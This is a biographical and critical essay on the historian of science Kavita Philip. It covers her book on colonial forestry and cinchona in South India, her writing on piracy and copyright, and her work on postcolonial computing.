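# Kavita Philip: career and work of a historian of science and technology

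## From physics to the history of colonial science, to 2004

Kavita Philip is a historian of science and technology who has written on forestry and botany in British India, on piracy and property, and on the politics of computing. She holds the President's Excellence Chair in Network Cultures at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. Her UBC faculty profile, *Kavita Philip*, also lists her as Professor of English and associated faculty in geography and in science and technology studies. Her first two degrees were in physics.

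Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies, and how these shape society and are shaped by it. The field's practice of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way matters a good deal for Philip's early work. An old-fashioned historian of science explains true beliefs by their truth, and looks for money, prejudice or rivalry only when scientists got something wrong. An STS scholar asks of both successes and failures who paid for the work, whose observations counted, and which instruments people trusted. Philip and her co-authors (2012) credit STS with refined methods for this "symmetrical study of truth and error", and then ask why anyone should borrow from postcolonial theory as well.

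Postcolonial theory is the study of how colonial rule shaped knowledge, culture and power, and how those effects last after independence. Its best-known early book, Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), argued that European learning about "the Orient" helped Europeans to rule it. If social arrangements shape science everywhere, then combining the two fields raises the question of how empire shaped it.

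### Physics, Cornell and Georgia Tech

Philip earned a B.Sc. in physics, with minors in chemistry and mathematics, at Stella Maris College in India, and then an M.S. in physics at the University of Iowa, according to a biography on her UBC course blog. The Scholar & Feminist Online's *Kavita Philip* lists the first degree as from the University of Madras, of which Stella Maris is a college. Philip earned her doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell University in 1996.

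By then Philip had already published a historical article on how the British moved a Peruvian tree to India. It appeared in the journal *Environment and History* in June 1995, and she later reused its subject and title in her first book. Her work on colonial botany therefore dates from her Cornell years, well before the book came out in the early 2000s.

Philip began her teaching career at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, in the School of Literature, Communication, and Culture, formerly an English department. The fullest account of these years is UBC's *President's Excellence Chair in Network Cultures*, the page announcing her later appointment. At Georgia Tech, she helped create a Bachelor of Science degree in Science, Technology and Culture. As part of this work, she updated English curricula from the 1980s by adding STS, speculative fiction, media studies and eco-criticism,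 the study of how literature treats the natural world.

She also founded and ran a project called "Science, Technology, and Race", and won the E. Roe Stamps award for excellence in teaching. UBC says the project "was heralded for its exemplary pedagogy and outreach", but UBC had just hired her, so the award is firmer evidence that the teaching was good. Race and science are also the subject of the book that Philip finished before leaving for the University of California, Irvine.

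### *Civilizing Natures*: the question and the setting

The book has two spellings and two publishers. Orient Longman in Hyderabad published it as *Civilising Natures*, and Rutgers University Press in New Jersey as *Civilizing Natures*, both with the subtitle *Race, Resources and Modernity in Colonial South India*. Sources disagree about which came first. Prasad Krishna's profile *Kavita Philip*, for the Centre for Internet and Society in India, gives Rutgers 2003 and Orient Longman 2004. The people who had the books on their desks give the opposite order. Liew (2005), reviewing the book alongside *Nature in the Global South*, a collection on environmental projects in Asia, dates the Orient Longman edition to 2003. Subramanian (2006), in *Kavita Philip, Civilizing Natures*, a review for the journal *Itinerario*, dates the Rutgers edition to 2004, and so does the University of Pennsylvania's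 library catalogue. The Indian edition therefore very probably came first. (American publishers sometimes print the coming year's date on a book they release in the autumn, so the gap may have been a matter of months.)

According to the blurb of the book's Indian edition, science was critical to building hegemony in the British Empire and also inspired rival ideas of progress, both among Indian elites and among people with no power. Hegemony is rule that people come to accept as common sense, so that force can stay in the background. An Indian nationalist who wanted laboratories and factories under Indian control, for instance, could use the colonisers' own measure of progress to argue that they should leave. Philip asks why science was so influential on both sides, and proposes that the answer lies in ideas about race and natural resources.

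Historians had long said that science served colonialism. *Civilizing Natures* (2004) adds that colonialism in turn shaped the character of nineteenth-century science, because botanists, anthropologists and foresters found their most important data (plants and people) in the colonies. What they could collect, and on what terms, depended on who governed there.

Philip tests this on a small area. The book covers the 1850s to the 1930s in the hilly, forested parts of the Madras Presidency, the British province that included much of South India. It concentrates on the Nilgiri Hills, where the main town was Ootacamund, or Ooty, a hill station where the British could escape the heat of the plains. Ooty is the book's first case, in a chapter titled "A local story: English mud". *English Mud*, an earlier article by Philip, proposed that colonial science can be studied as a kind of culture.

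The next four chapters cover forests, plantations, ethnographers and Christianity. The same people, the hill tribes, appear in all four. Ethnographers studied them, revenue officials managed them, plantation contractors recruited them and missionaries set out to modernise them. Each profession had its own reason for wanting to know who the tribes were and where to find them.

### Forests, plantations and "mixed modernity"

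Scientific forestry treats a forest as a stock of timber, which foresters survey, reserve, and cut on a schedule that lets the trees grow back. People who already live in the forest and use it complicate this scheme. According to Niels Brimnes's review *Kavita Philip, Civilising natures* (2005) in the journal *Medical History*, Philip found that colonial writers dealt with this problem by describing the natives in two incompatible ways, sometimes as part of nature and sometimes as a threat to its proper management. The department that managed nature could use the first description to justify managing the tribes too, and the second to justify restricting them.

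Philip argued that scientific forestry served to control the forest tribes as well as the forests, and to turn the tribes into the labour pool that forestry required. Ravikumar, a later historian of Indian forests writing in the *Indian Journal of History of Science*, regards this as her main contribution to the subject.

Philip then develops the idea of "mixed modernity", which Brimnes considers particularly fruitful. In the hills she studies, the modern, scientific management of forests and plantations required the preservation of "pre-modern" hierarchies and labour relations, and perhaps even their reinforcement. This differs from the usual account of colonial modernisation, shared by its admirers and many of its critics, in which new methods replace old customs. A botanist could choose the species and spacing of the trees, but could not get several hundred people to work on a hillside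 for low pay. Contractors could do that through existing relations of authority and dependence, so managers who relied on those relations had every reason to preserve them.

If this is right, some of what officials called backward in the hills was part of how the modern enterprise ran, rather than a leftover from before British rule. A sceptic could reply that planters all over the world took labour wherever they found it, and that the science was incidental. Philip's forestry material is the best answer to this objection, because in forestry the scientific programme itself helped make the labour available. The objection is stronger for the plantations, where contractors would presumably have used much the same methods even if the crop had been chosen by guesswork.

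In the chapter on ethnographers, Philip asks, "how was the native constructed as an object of scientific knowledge?" "Constructed" means that observers put together the categories in an ethnographer's report (the primitive tribe, the criminal tribe) for particular purposes. In her account, such racial ideas then helped to criminalise and domesticate people whom the administration found unruly.

Brimnes likes this chapter least because it is much longer than the others, takes up a question that many studies of colonial ethnography had already answered, and digresses into a general discussion of James Mill and Karl Marx that adds nothing new. The complaint about novelty seems fair, as historians had been writing about colonial anthropology for decades by 2003. Still, the book would be incomplete without the ethnographers, since the foresters and planters needed someone to tell them what kind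 of people they were dealing with.

In the chapter on Christianity, Philip argues that religion and science were opposed only on the surface in the hills. Missionaries and scientific administrators both wanted mobile people to settle in one place, where it was easier to control them. Both also admired the hardworking citizen of an industrial nation and measured the "lazy" native against that figure. Brimnes found this convincing. It also supports the larger argument about hegemony. If preachers and foresters, who disagreed about so much, pressed the same ideal on the same villages, people there would find it hard to see that ideal as just one opinion among others.

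### The tree

The last case, "A global story: imperial science rescues a tree", moves from the hills to the Andes and back. It is based on Philip's 1995 article *Imperial Science Rescues a Tree*, and it is where the method is easiest to see.

The tree is cinchona, whose bark contains quinine, for a long time the only effective drug against malaria. During the nineteenth century the number of British troops in India rose, and more women and children joined the colonial administrators there. Malaria killed thousands of the English in India. Quinine therefore became a government concern, but South America had a monopoly on the trade. Philip describes the British response as an ambitious plan that led to a worldwide network, with explorers to find and collect plants, botanists to organise the knowledge, a centralised system of botanical gardens, and a colonial science of managing natural resources.

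The plan depended on knowledge that already existed in the northern Andes. Nobody cultivated cinchona in South America. Bark collectors, or *cascarilleros*, searched dense forest for wild trees and had to go further in as demand grew. They used a tree's age and location to judge which had the best bark, stripped it in pieces neither too thin nor too thick, and laid it out to dry. Without their help, a European botanist would have had no quick way to tell which trees were worth harvesting.

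Britain gave the job to Clements Markham, whom Philip describes as an East India Company employee and amateur geographer who volunteered to search the Peruvian forests for the tree. The Garden History Blog's *Mr McIvor and “the commodity that changed the world”* (2025) calls him Geographer to the Foreign Office and says that he had already spent a couple of years travelling in Peru. The Dutch, meanwhile, sent cinchona plants grown from seed in Holland to their botanic garden on Java. The British planners chose to send their plants to the hills of central Sri Lanka and to the Nilgiris around Ooty, where Markham already knew a gardener, William McIvor.

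This grew into a substantial business. According to Veale's *Exploring the historical geography of the Nilgiri cinchona plantations*, the government's Nilgiri plantations covered 1,200 acres on four sites by 1871. By then, regular consignments of bark were going to the London market. A chemist, John Broughton, worked at Ootacamund to support J. E. Howard's analyses in London. Harvesting the bark took a lot of labour and great skill. McIvor's first idea was to make the trees branch close to the ground and to cut alternate branches each year, so that each tree could put out new shoots.

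Andean collectors knew how to find good bark, and workers in the Nilgiris knew how to harvest it, but others got the credit. Markham told the story himself in memoirs and in a popular book, *Peruvian Bark* (1880). The trade helped to legitimise imperial botanists as authorities on colonial agriculture, according to the Kerala Museum, and made Kew Gardens in London a powerful hub among the colonial botanical gardens.

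The symmetry of STS is useful here. A collector in the Andes who can pick out a rich tree and a chemist who can measure the quinine in a sample are both finding out which bark is good. The chemist's method has the advantages of being more exact and easier to use elsewhere, but these don't explain why his result should count as science and bring him a reputation, while the collector's counts as a local knack and brings him a day's wage. Part of the explanation must be who owned the gardens, the ships and the printing presses. Brimnes points out that historians of colonial medicine already knew this pattern, in which colonial science takes over local knowledge and transforms it. Philip contributes a case where one can follow it across two continents.

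The word "rescues" in the title suggests concern for the tree, but the motives Philip lists are the health of the British in India and worry about somebody else's monopoly. She examines the rhetoric of colonial science alongside its economic and political functions, and asks how people come to see a transfer like this as progress. She argues that the answer needs at least three fields. Science studies can examine how knowledge of the tree became authoritative, but it had to draw on colonial political economy to study who profited and on environmental history to study what happened to forests and land.

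The evidence has a weakness that comes with the subject. The article follows the official records of the quinine story, particularly Markham's memoirs, and the book draws mainly on printed reports from the Tamil Nadu State Archives. Philip reads these against the grain, looking for the people whom the officials mention in passing. This method works well for showing what administrators wanted and how they justified it, but less well for showing what bark collectors or plantation workers thought, because they didn't write the reports. This limitation most affects the second half of the book's question, about the ideas of progress that the powerless formed for themselves.

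### How reviewers received it

Journals in several fields reviewed the book. Besides the reviews in *Medical History* and *Itinerario*, IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, lists a 2005 review by Abha Sur in *Science as Culture*. Sur was well suited to review the book, having written on the physicist Meghnad Saha's critique of the state of science in India.

Brimnes, a historian at the University of Aarhus, wrote a detailed and mostly favourable assessment. He praises Philip for keeping the wider colonial framework in view while staying close to one group of hills, and for insisting that scholars must analyse discourses together with specific social practices. He thinks she "generally succeeds" in doing so herself. This is real praise because the book draws partly on postcolonial theory, which historians often accuse of studying texts and neglecting what people did. He rates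 the chapters on forests and plantations highest. He adds that a chapter on medicine would have fitted easily, and that something like medical history appears only at the end, in the discussion of cinchona.

His main criticism is that the book is not coherent. He finds the introduction and the second chapter "a bit flimsy", and he can quote Philip in support of the wider criticism. She writes that each chapter takes "a different slice" of the history of science in India, and that she wants "to unravel many little stories" that the big histories of nationalism tend to lose. So Philip chose this form on purpose, but it leaves readers to piece together much of the strongest part of the book, its argument that the forester, the planter, the ethnographer and the missionary were all working on the same people.

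## Irvine, edited volumes and the essays on piracy, from 2003

Philip had joined Women's Studies at Irvine by 2005, when she thanked an Irvine research centre for funding her work on piracy. She may have moved slightly earlier, since an early profile by the Topological Media Lab, where she was an affiliate scholar, gives her Irvine title and describes *Civilizing Natures* as a recent book. The author's note in *¿Qué es la autoría tecnológica?* (2008), a Spanish translation of her first essay on piracy, lists her as still an associate professor in Women's Studies, with affiliations in anthropology and history. By 2014 she had changed departments, and *Postcolonial Piracy* (Eckstein and Schwarz, 2014) lists her as associate professor of history, with affiliations in anthropology and informatics. Paul Dourish, with whom she and Lilly Irani wrote on postcolonial computing from 2010, was in the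 informatics department.

According to UBC, she also ran the Graduate Feminist Emphasis and graduate studies in history, and founded a research group on science, technology and race with Nahum Chandler, a scholar of the Black American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. UBC gives no dates for these, but the group clearly continued the subject of her project at Georgia Tech and had nearly the same name.

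Philip directed Irvine's Critical Theory Institute from 2008 to 2011. According to the introduction to her Toronto talk *Feminist Transnational Technoscience Studies* (2016), she helped to write, coordinate and edit the Institute's *Poor Theory: Notes Toward a Manifesto*. The idea came from Ackbar Abbas, who developed it with David Theo Goldberg before the Institute took it in a somewhat different direction. Abbas's own version, *Poor Theory*, describes a way of working with limited means on problems that have no clear solution. The poor theorist borrows and improvises with whatever is at hand instead of starting from scratch. Abbas says this is no licence for sloppy theorising, though his notes don't explain how to tell the two apart. He called the text "an open source manifesto" and invited others to develop it, which fitted Philip's own writing at the time on who gets to own ideas.

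### Four edited volumes

Between 2003 and 2008 Philip also co-edited four collections. She edited *Constructing Human Rights in the Age of Globalization* (2003) with Mahmood Monshipouri, Neil Englehart and Andrew Nathan. The next two were issues of the journal *Radical History Review*: *Multiple Contentions*, with Andor Skotnes, and *Homeland Securities* (Fall 2005), with David Serlin and E. Reilly. Krishna's profile dates *Multiple Contentions* to 2003 in one place and to Winter 2004 in another. *Homeland Securities* won the Council of Editors of Learned Journals' prize for the best special issue of 2005.

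The fourth, *Tactical Biopolitics: Art, Activism, and Technoscience* (2008), is the closest to her own field. Technoscience means science and technology treated as one intertwined activity. Biopolitics is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for government that works on the life and health of a whole population, through public health and the census, for example. "Tactical" recalls tactical media, the name that artists and activists gave to quick, cheap interventions made with whatever technology they could get. Philip's co-editor, Beatriz da Costa, was an artist who made such work. The MIT Press published the book in its Leonardo series, which later included Gary Hall's *Pirate Philosophy*.

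The book is about who gets a say in the life sciences besides life scientists. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins contributed to its discussion of race and genetics, and Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, wrote on humans and other animals. Another contributor was the activist Mark Harrington of the Treatment Action Group, which grew out of the American AIDS movement. Patients and their friends in that movement had taught themselves enough about drugs and immunology to argue with researchers over how to run clinical trials. The Critical Art Ensemble, an art collective that did simple biology in public so that audiences could see how it worked, also contributed. Such work could be risky after September 2001. In 2004 the FBI investigated one of the collective's members, Steve Kurtz, over the bacteria and laboratory equipment he kept at home for art projects.

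Like the Andean bark collectors in the cinchona story, the AIDS activists knew things that the experts needed, but unlike the collectors, they gained a place in the experts' discussions. Philip was also asking, about software, why some outsiders become recognised contributors while others remain suppliers or suspects.

### The pirate function

"What Is a Technological Author?" appeared in *Postcolonial Studies* in 2005. The US Supreme Court was then considering *MGM v. Grokster*, in which film studios wanted to hold the makers of file-sharing software responsible for how people used it. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Stanford and the best-known advocate of looser copyright, filed a brief on Grokster's side.

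Lessig's case for reform rests on the fact that copyright law applies whenever someone makes a copy. Reading a printed book ten times makes no copies, so the law did not apply to it. Opening an electronic book does make a copy, so a publisher can use the law to enforce a licence that allows only one reading. In *Free Culture* (2004) Lessig argued that copyright had spread in this way, almost by accident, into ordinary reading and creative work, and that young people who cut up and recombined films and songs were suffering for it. But he insisted that he was not defending everyone who copied. Some businesses, especially in Asia and Eastern Europe, did nothing but copy other people's work and sell it, and he called this "piracy plain and simple".

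Philip noticed how much Lessig needed these people. When opponents said that he had no respect for property, he could point to a kind of copying that he too condemned. In his brief he compared defenders of file sharing to gun owners, who can support lawful gun use without endorsing the murder of policemen. She also noticed that he soon stopped mentioning Eastern Europe and referred only to "Asian piracy". In her reading, he treated the student with a fast university connection as a creator whom the law had misunderstood, but did not want reform to go so far as to protect the street vendor in Beijing.

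Her own example is the Hailong market in Beijing, where a boxed copy of Windows XP cost $245 and an unlabelled disc with the same program cost $5.50. *Forbes* called the unlabelled disc fake in a 2003 cover story that showed a small dragon swallowing Bill Gates's head. Yet the same article was hopeful about a Chinese partner of Microsoft whose new building looked just like a Silicon Valley office. Some forms of copying America were therefore acceptable, and much legal and journalistic work went into defining which forms those were.

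Philip's concept of the "pirate function" adapts the "author function" from Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?". Foucault argued that, besides identifying a person, an author's name groups certain texts together, shapes how readers interpret them, and gives the authorities someone to reward or punish. The pirate function is the corresponding role that the figure of the pirate plays in defining who counts as a legitimate author or owner. It leads to a set of questions that can be asked about any dispute over copying, including "Who can be a pirate? Who does not need to be a pirate?"

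Philip draws on colonial history to address the second question. She points out that Britain sent its colonies railways, roads, munitions and army medicine, which gave few individuals access to stores of information. The empire also took things without permission, and she remarks that one could accuse Kew Gardens of piracy.

Lessig had answered at least part of this. He knew that the United States had declined to protect foreign copyrights for its first hundred years, but he thought this a weak excuse for other countries, because American law had allowed the copying, whereas the Asian countries had adopted laws against it. In his view, a country that wants to be sovereign has to treat its laws as its own, wherever they came from. Philip replied that this makes law look ["hermetically sealed off from history"], as Sarkar quotes her.

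A decade later, the media scholar Bhaskar Sarkar took up her criticism in *Media Piracy and the Terrorist Boogeyman* (2016), objecting that Lessig never considers whether plain copying might have value for local cultures and informal economies. The argument about sovereignty depends heavily on the word "adopted", because since 1994 every member of the World Trade Organization has had to meet minimum standards of copyright protection under the TRIPS agreement. A government could refuse only by staying out of the main system of world trade, so it had little choice.

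A scholar whom Tushnet (2009) quotes on her copyright blog is kinder to Lessig, criticizing his neglect of non-transformative copying but allowing that he had to be careful when pitching reform to Americans. This seems right, since Lessig had already lost one case at the Supreme Court, and a brief defending Beijing's disc sellers would not have helped Grokster. The need for caution explains why he drew the line where he did, but it also supports Philip's point that the Asian pirate was useful to him.

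### From pirates to the figure of the pirate

In the summer of 2004 Philip met a different kind of advocate in Bangalore, the lawyer Lawrence Liang, whom her essay calls "the other Lawrence". Liang pointed out that remixing needs fast connections and powerful computers. A film on disc for under a dollar might involve no creativity, but it gave access to people who would otherwise have had none. In later work Liang gives the example of Malegaon, an Indian town with its own small film industry. Pirated cassettes and discs, and the video shops and theatres that grew up around them, gave local film-makers an education and a way to reach an audience.

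Liang's argument is the better defense of piracy because he names a benefit that someone could check. Philip liked it but suspected that he somewhat romanticized a culture without authors. By 2014 she had moved further from his position. In her chapter in *Postcolonial Piracy*, "Keep on Copyin' in the Free World?", which takes its title from a Neil Young song, she says outright that the pirate is less interesting as a hero than as a clue to how people distinguish lawful from criminal attitudes to property.

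The chapter's main tool is the boundary object, an idea that Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer developed in 1989 from the history of a zoology museum. A boundary object is something that several groups can use together without agreeing on what it is. An amateur collector and a professional zoologist, for example, may want the same stuffed bird for different reasons. Philip treats the pirate as a boundary object. Film studios put people who copy files in the same class as robbers at sea, although the owner of a copied file still has the file. Opponents of copyright accept the name and use it with pride. Campaigners against "biopiracy" apply it to Western companies that patent other people's plants and remedies. All of them are arguing about property, and a historian can follow the argument by tracking how each group uses the word "pirate".

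She compares this with the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871, under which the British declared whole communities in India to be criminal by nature. In the Toronto talk, an earlier version of the chapter, Philip traces the law partly to the need for a settled workforce in the hills, a theme of her first book. Historians can therefore learn a good deal about the colonial state's aims by studying the "criminal tribe", and she thinks we can learn as much about the present by studying the pirate.

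Philip mentions in the same talk that people at Irvine's law school grew anxious when she blurred the definition of a pirate. Their anxiety is understandable, because a judge has to decide whether a particular person broke a particular law, and knowing that "pirate" is a contested figure doesn't help much. Nor does it help a film-maker in Malegaon work out whether stricter enforcement would put him out of business. Other scholars in the field took a more empirical approach. Ravi Sundaram studied the bazaars and face-to-face trade through which people in Delhi got their media. Joe Karaganis, after research in several countries, reached a conclusion close to Philip's own, that piracy is better understood as a product of arguments over enforcement than as a description of specific behaviour.

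The supposed link between piracy and terrorism tests the two approaches. Sarkar examines a RAND Corporation report on the link, funded by the Motion Picture Association of America. RAND's researchers admit that their three case studies hardly support firm conclusions, but the report's summary uses the phrase "clear evidence". A later study for the Social Science Research Council, covering countries such as Brazil, India and Russia, found no systematic link. Sarkar applies Philip's method to a new case, arguing that the figure of the "pirate-terrorist" matters whether or not many such people exist. But researchers had to study actual pirates to show that the figure had little basis in fact.

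### The "foreign infringing site"

Philip gave a firmer example of the argument in a lecture at Berkeley in March 2021, *Studies In Unauthorized Reproduction*. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in October 2011, was partly aimed at "foreign infringing sites". American courts had little power over the owners of such sites. If the Attorney General could not find anyone with a US address to sue, the bill would have allowed an action against the site's domain name instead.

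SOPA would have interfered with the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address of a computer. The system depends on every server giving the same answer to the same query. Under SOPA, a user in the United States might have got no answer when asking for a site that a user in Sweden could still reach. Legal scholars writing in the *Stanford Law Review* compared this to taking a sledgehammer to the internet's core infrastructure. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia, Reddit and many other sites blacked out their pages in protest, and the bill stalled.

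Philip emphasizes the word "foreign". She draws on the copyright scholar Jessica Litman, who traced the American story about piracy to a fear of foreigners stealing American property, especially the Japanese in the 1980s. The film studios had tried to stop Sony from selling its Betamax video recorder, and their chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, told Congress that the machine was to film producers and the public what the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, by five votes to four, because the recorder also had lawful uses. In Philip's account, SOPA's drafters invoked the threat of foreign thieves again, but it no longer frightened people who had grown up online.

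The bill probably specified "foreign" sites simply because American courts could already reach domestic ones. That doesn't explain why its supporters expected so little trouble. Philip's account is more helpful here, although she concedes that her point about generations is speculation. She has better evidence in a 2017 study by Benjamin and Gail De Kosnik and Jingyi Li, who mapped downloads of popular television programmes. They found that downloading began all over the world at once and was unusually heavy in places where a global technological elite lived. This is evidence against the idea that piracy is a habit of backward countries and, more weakly, against the idea that it is the resistance of the poor.

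By 2021, streaming companies had found it more profitable to rent people access than to pursue them for copying, and Philip argued that these companies were exploiting markets that pirates had opened up. Jaclyn Zhou, a doctoral student in the audience, observed that companies now tried to protect Japanese animation from pirates, so the old picture of Asians as mere copiers no longer fitted. Mark Stewart, writing in from New Zealand, noted that Marvel films are easy to pirate but Indigenous or independent work is much harder to find. Philip agreed with both. She thought the next dispute would be over India's new internet rules, where critics were again warning that a government would break the internet, and where the foreign threat was now to India's reputation.

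### The announced books

Philip has announced three books from these years, and none seems to have appeared. The first was *Going Native: Cyberculture and the Millennial Fantasies of Globalization*, with Terry Harpold, who had shown how internet maps of the 1990s revived the image of Africa as a dark continent. The Topological Media Lab listed it as forthcoming from Routledge in the mid-2000s, but it is missing from Philip's later lists of books, so she and Harpold probably dropped it.

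By 2014 Philip was working on *Proper Knowledge*, a study of technology and property. In Toronto she explained the title as a play on "proper" and "property", saying that a proper citizen is someone who owns things correctly and respects what others own. By 2021 her biography no longer included that title, and the work may have gone into her third book, *Studies in Unauthorized Reproduction*, which shares its name with the Berkeley lecture. The host of the lecture called the book "very soon to be released". In May 2026 a UBC climate-justice profile still listed it as forthcoming from the MIT Press.

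## Postcolonial computing with Lilly Irani and Paul Dourish, 2010 to 2012

While directing the Critical Theory Institute, Philip began to write with people who studied and designed computer systems. In April 2010 she and four co-authors published *Postcolonial Computing: A Lens on Design and Development* at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. In 2012 she and two of those co-authors published a longer article, *Postcolonial Computing: A Tactical Survey*, in the STS journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values*.

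Lilly Irani, the first author of the conference paper, was a doctoral student in informatics at Irvine and was also taking the Graduate Feminist Emphasis, which Philip ran for a time. Irani studied how design methods travel between the United States, Europe and India. *Difference Work*, by Irani and Sengul-Jones, describes her as both a cultural theorist and a computer scientist. Paul Dourish was a professor of informatics with courtesy appointments in computer science and anthropology, and had written a well-known book on how people make sense of computers through physical and social activity. Janet Vertesi, also in informatics, had a Cornell doctorate in STS, as Philip did. Rebecca Grinter taught interactive computing at Georgia Tech, Philip's old university. Philip was the group's historian, and the conference paper cites her first essay on piracy.

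### A lens on design

Engineers and charities had long been taking computers to poor countries to reduce poverty or widen education, work known as information and communication technology for development (ICT4D). Many of these projects failed. Irani, Vertesi and colleagues (2010) give the example of an electric light that European designers made for use in Africa. The designers sealed its parts together so that users couldn't break them. But the power source was sometimes far from the room that needed light, and nobody could adapt the sealed kit to reach it.

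The usual remedy was to learn more about the users and fit the product to them. Philip and her co-authors thought this left too much unexamined, including the designers. They used the term postcolonial computing for an approach that examines how unequal global histories and economies shape the design, making and use of computers everywhere. They claimed that postcolonial conditions affect Sweden as much as Kenya. This is surely too strong, but they needed only the weaker claim that a cheap laptop in Stockholm also depends on mining and low-paid work elsewhere.

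The paper proposes four changes in how designers think, beginning with culture. One author had been a summer intern at a multinational company developing a sensor network to help elderly people stay independent at home. The company was considering selling it in Brazil, Russia, India and China but had little money for travel, so the intern looked for examples of these national cultures among immigrants in a mid-sized American town. The families called themselves American in some contexts and foreign in others, and relied on people and technologies in more than one country.

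The company was using a taxonomic model of culture, in which each person belongs to one culture with stable traits that a designer can look up. Geert Hofstede's popular scales for comparing countries use this model. The authors prefer a generative model, in which people keep producing culture as they deal with each other, and each person takes part in several cultures at once, such as those of a nation, a profession and a family. Suppose one person in the study was an Indian grandmother. A researcher using the taxonomic model would ask what Indians think about ageing, and expect the answer to hold in Delhi too. With the generative model, the researcher would ask how she and her children share out her care now, and what might change if there were sensors in the house. The second question is more useful to a designer, because the product is supposed to change what people do. It is less useful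 to a manager choosing which of four countries to enter first, and the authors don't offer a substitute for the national averages such a manager would use.

They next propose treating development as a historical program with its own interests and habits, rather than a neutral name for progress. HealthWorks, an American non-governmental organisation, wanted to create a market for water filters among poor Indians. It hired an Indian firm, D-Design, to test prototypes in people's homes. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres looking for the household described in their brief, which was poor, often ill and drank from a dirty river. "Where is the poverty?!" one of them cried when the team met afterwards. Many villagers seemed content with their water. Others blamed health problems on too much fluoride in the wells, which the filter couldn't remove.

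HealthWorks decided not to work on fluoride. Cheap filters for bacteria already existed in richer markets, while a fluoride filter would have needed longer research for a problem that seemed less universal. Meanwhile, local activists were campaigning for a public solution. Philip and her coauthors connect this to the anthropologist James Ferguson's argument that aid agencies in Lesotho treated political problems, such as farmers' loss of land to settlers, as technical ones. The villagers' contentment is weak evidence, since people can be proud of water that is full of bacteria. The fluoride decision is much better evidence, because HealthWorks had paid for research into what users needed and then stuck with the product it already had.

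The authors also want designers to notice uneven economic relations. In Peru in the early 2000s, activists urged the government to use free software, first to make the country less dependent on foreign companies, and later to keep access to information under public control. Ease of use, which HCI researchers usually measure, was only part of the software's appeal.

The last change concerns cultural epistemologies, meaning different communities' ideas of what counts as knowing something and who may pass it on. In February 2009 a Skype call connected ten people working on a project through which Yolngu experts in northern Australia could teach university classes from their homelands. A researcher suggested that one of the Yolngu teachers discuss a story, the Turtle dreaming, on camera with her brother. The Yolngu observe an avoidance relationship between brothers and sisters, but the difficulty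 she raised was that she was on her grandmother's land, where she had no authority to tell the story. She would have had that authority at her home settlement, but the mobile signal there was poor, and the delay on the satellite phone made video hard to use. Her right to tell the story depended on where she was, whereas designers generally assume that they can collect knowledge in one place and use it in another.

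Irani and colleagues then redescribe design work as engagement, articulation and translation. Engagement is the meeting between designers and the people or activity they are designing for, and its success depends partly on its history. Participatory design, in which workers help to specify the systems they will use, grew up in Scandinavia, where unions already had a say in how workplaces ran. Researchers have had trouble reproducing it elsewhere. In articulation, designers turn what they saw into a statement of needs. For example, the One Laptop Per Child project stated the need as a computer for each child and gave its laptop small keys, although critics thought that families or communities might have been better owners. Translation turns the stated needs into a technology. Irani and colleagues argue that each translation serves somebody's purpose and leaves something out, though designers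 tend to assume that it preserves the meaning.

### Five tactics

Philip, Irani and Dourish wrote *Postcolonial Computing* (2012) for STS scholars as well as designers. They complained that many attempts to make STS global had used a "mix and stir" method, adding a case from Asia or Africa without changing the questions. They offered five tactics for finding different questions. They used "tactic" to mean a small, opportunistic response to unequal power, as opposed to a grand strategy, and cited the Institute's *Poor Theory* manifesto in their note on the word.

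The first example is One Laptop Per Child, a project that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started with a plan to sell cheap, rugged laptops to governments in huge numbers. Many countries pulled out, and the project turned to donors in rich countries, who could buy one laptop for themselves and one for a child abroad. A 30-second advertisement showed Asian and African children bent over manual work, and then an African boy firing an automatic weapon at bottles while the narrator said, "Kids learn fast." Then it cut to African boys in collared shirts absorbed in their laptops. The authors asked what the advertisement left out, including why the boy might have had a gun and who could have made a laptop so cheaply.

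Their tactic here is to trace a technology back through everything that makes it possible and ask why people take some of those things for granted. They pair a photograph of two girls using the laptop with a photograph of the women who assembled it, posing on the factory line as production began. Reports about the project named its founder, Nicholas Negroponte, and praised its programmers, but hardly anyone in ICT4D or HCI paid attention to the women.

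Philip, Irani and Dourish look for the work that a system of rules about technology excludes as it takes shape. During the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil protected its market for companies that designed computers in the country. One of them, Unitron, took apart a Macintosh, worked out how to make a compatible machine with local skills and materials, and called it the "Mac de periferia" (Mac of the periphery). Apple had no intellectual property protection for the Macintosh in Brazil, but it pressured the government and businesses there, and work that had looked patriotic came to be seen as piracy.

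This is close to Philip's earlier argument about the pirate function, with a company in place of the street vendor. The case also shows that reverse engineering a computer and manufacturing it reliably is difficult, skilled work, whatever one thinks of the right to do it. The authors add that Xerox sued Apple in 1989, accusing it of copying the Xerox Star. They suggest that people remember that dispute because those who knew the Xerox research centre could tell its story in influential places. They want historians to ask which other inventors had no one to speak for them.

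Philip, Irani and Dourish recommend responding to claims that two cultures are inherently different by explaining the technology and the culture in the same way, then studying how each helps to make the other. Erin, a business analyst at a large American internet company, worked with a team in India that looked for customers who might pay for a higher level of service. The Americans rejected many of the Indian team's suggestions because the businesses had dull technology, poorly designed websites and names they didn't recognise. The Americans couldn't explain what they wanted instead, so they gave the team quantitative tasks that left less room for judgment. "They are strong at math," Erin said, but less good at things that needed gut feeling.

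Erin attributed the trouble to national character. But the Americans worked at headquarters, so their taste determined which leads counted as good. Once the Indian team was doing mostly arithmetic, nobody would see much of its business judgment, so the stereotype could easily have helped produce the evidence that seemed to support it.

The same tactic applies when people praise a culture. *Jugaad* is an Indian word for improvised repair and invention. One example is a postal service that prints emails and delivers them by hand, for ten rupees, to people without computers. Newspapers and business groups in India had begun to promote jugaad as a national talent, and one columnist joked about a "jugaad gene". The authors treat jugaad as a practice to study on equal terms with Western engineering, but not as an inborn gift. They suspect that some people enjoy calling their work jugaad, or find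 it useful, because it lets them say that Indians innovate both like everyone else and in their own way.

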